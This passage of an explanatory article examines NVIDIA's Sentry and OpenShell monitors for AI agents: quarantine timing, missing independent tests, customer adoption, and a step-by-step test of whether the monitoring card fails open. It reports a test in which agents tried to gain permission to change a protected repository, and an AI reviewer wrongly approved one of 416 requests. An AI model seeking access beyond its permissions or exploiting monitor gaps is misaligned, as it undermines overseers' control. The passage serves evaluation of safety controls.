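NVIDIA's main performance claim is that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. That interval corresponds to A in the timing condition, the time needed to reach the safe state, and does not include detection time.

Detection could easily take longer. NVIDIA says that Sentry's AI models can examine messages inline, where a request waits for the verdict, or out of band, where the request goes ahead while the model examines a copy. If a verdict takes 300 milliseconds and the quarantine takes 5, an out-of-band check would let through about six writes from the script that writes 20 records a second. An inline check would let none through, but it would delay every request by 300 milliseconds, adding ten minutes to a job with 2,000 requests in sequence.

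Involving people would slow the response further. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI told members of Congress in September that it wants monitors that can halt serious activity by themselves; its staff must now pause such activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

### Deployments and missing tests

Neither NVIDIA nor anyone else appears to have published a crash test of Sentry. HotHardware noted at launch that there were few details about what containment in milliseconds means. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted activity.

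Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes NVIDIA's test of OpenShell, in which agents tried to gain permission to change a protected code repository during ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one request. OpenShell rejected the resulting rule before it took effect, and no agent changed the repository. This is useful evidence that a fixed check can catch another component's mistake, but NVIDIA was testing access rules on a working system, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the host or the card crashes.

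| Claim | Source of the claim | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry keeps working if the host is compromised | NVIDIA | None found |
| Sentry quarantines an agent within milliseconds | NVIDIA | None found |
| Sentry keeps working after a kernel panic on the host | Follows from the design | None found |
| OpenShell blocked every unauthorised change in the experiment | NVIDIA | None found |

Reports about the platform's customers include little about Sentry itself. NVIDIA says more than 100 organisations are working with the platform's technologies, but Sentry is optional and, according to HotHardware, was available only on NVIDIA's own servers at launch. According to Biometric Update, SpaceXAI says it uses the platform, and Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging service, Slack. Biometric Update describes Scale AI, which supplies AI data and software, as still working towards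 an integration, but Help Net Security quoted Scale AI's chief executive at the launch as saying the company was already using the reference design. A company that uses only OpenShell runs its monitor on the same kernel as its agent.

In October NVIDIA extended the design under the name OpenShell Reference Architecture and said it was available immediately. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026), the banks BBVA and Santander were still exploring it. The architecture also covers smaller machines, such as the DGX Spark, for agents in shops, factories and robots. Sentry needs supported hardware, so a buyer of a smaller machine should check whether that machine has any monitor outside the host's kernel.

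A customer with one server could test most of the open questions in an afternoon:

1. Run an agent that sends a numbered request every second, and record the requests on the card.
2. Trigger a kernel panic on the host. Check that the card's log continues, and measure how long the card takes to report the silence.
3. Restart the host, and check whether the card restarts with it.
4. Kill the gateway program on the card. If numbered requests still reach the model, the gateway fails open.
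5. Restart the gateway, freeze the software that sets the forwarding rules, and withdraw the agent's permission. If requests still get through, the card is following old rules.
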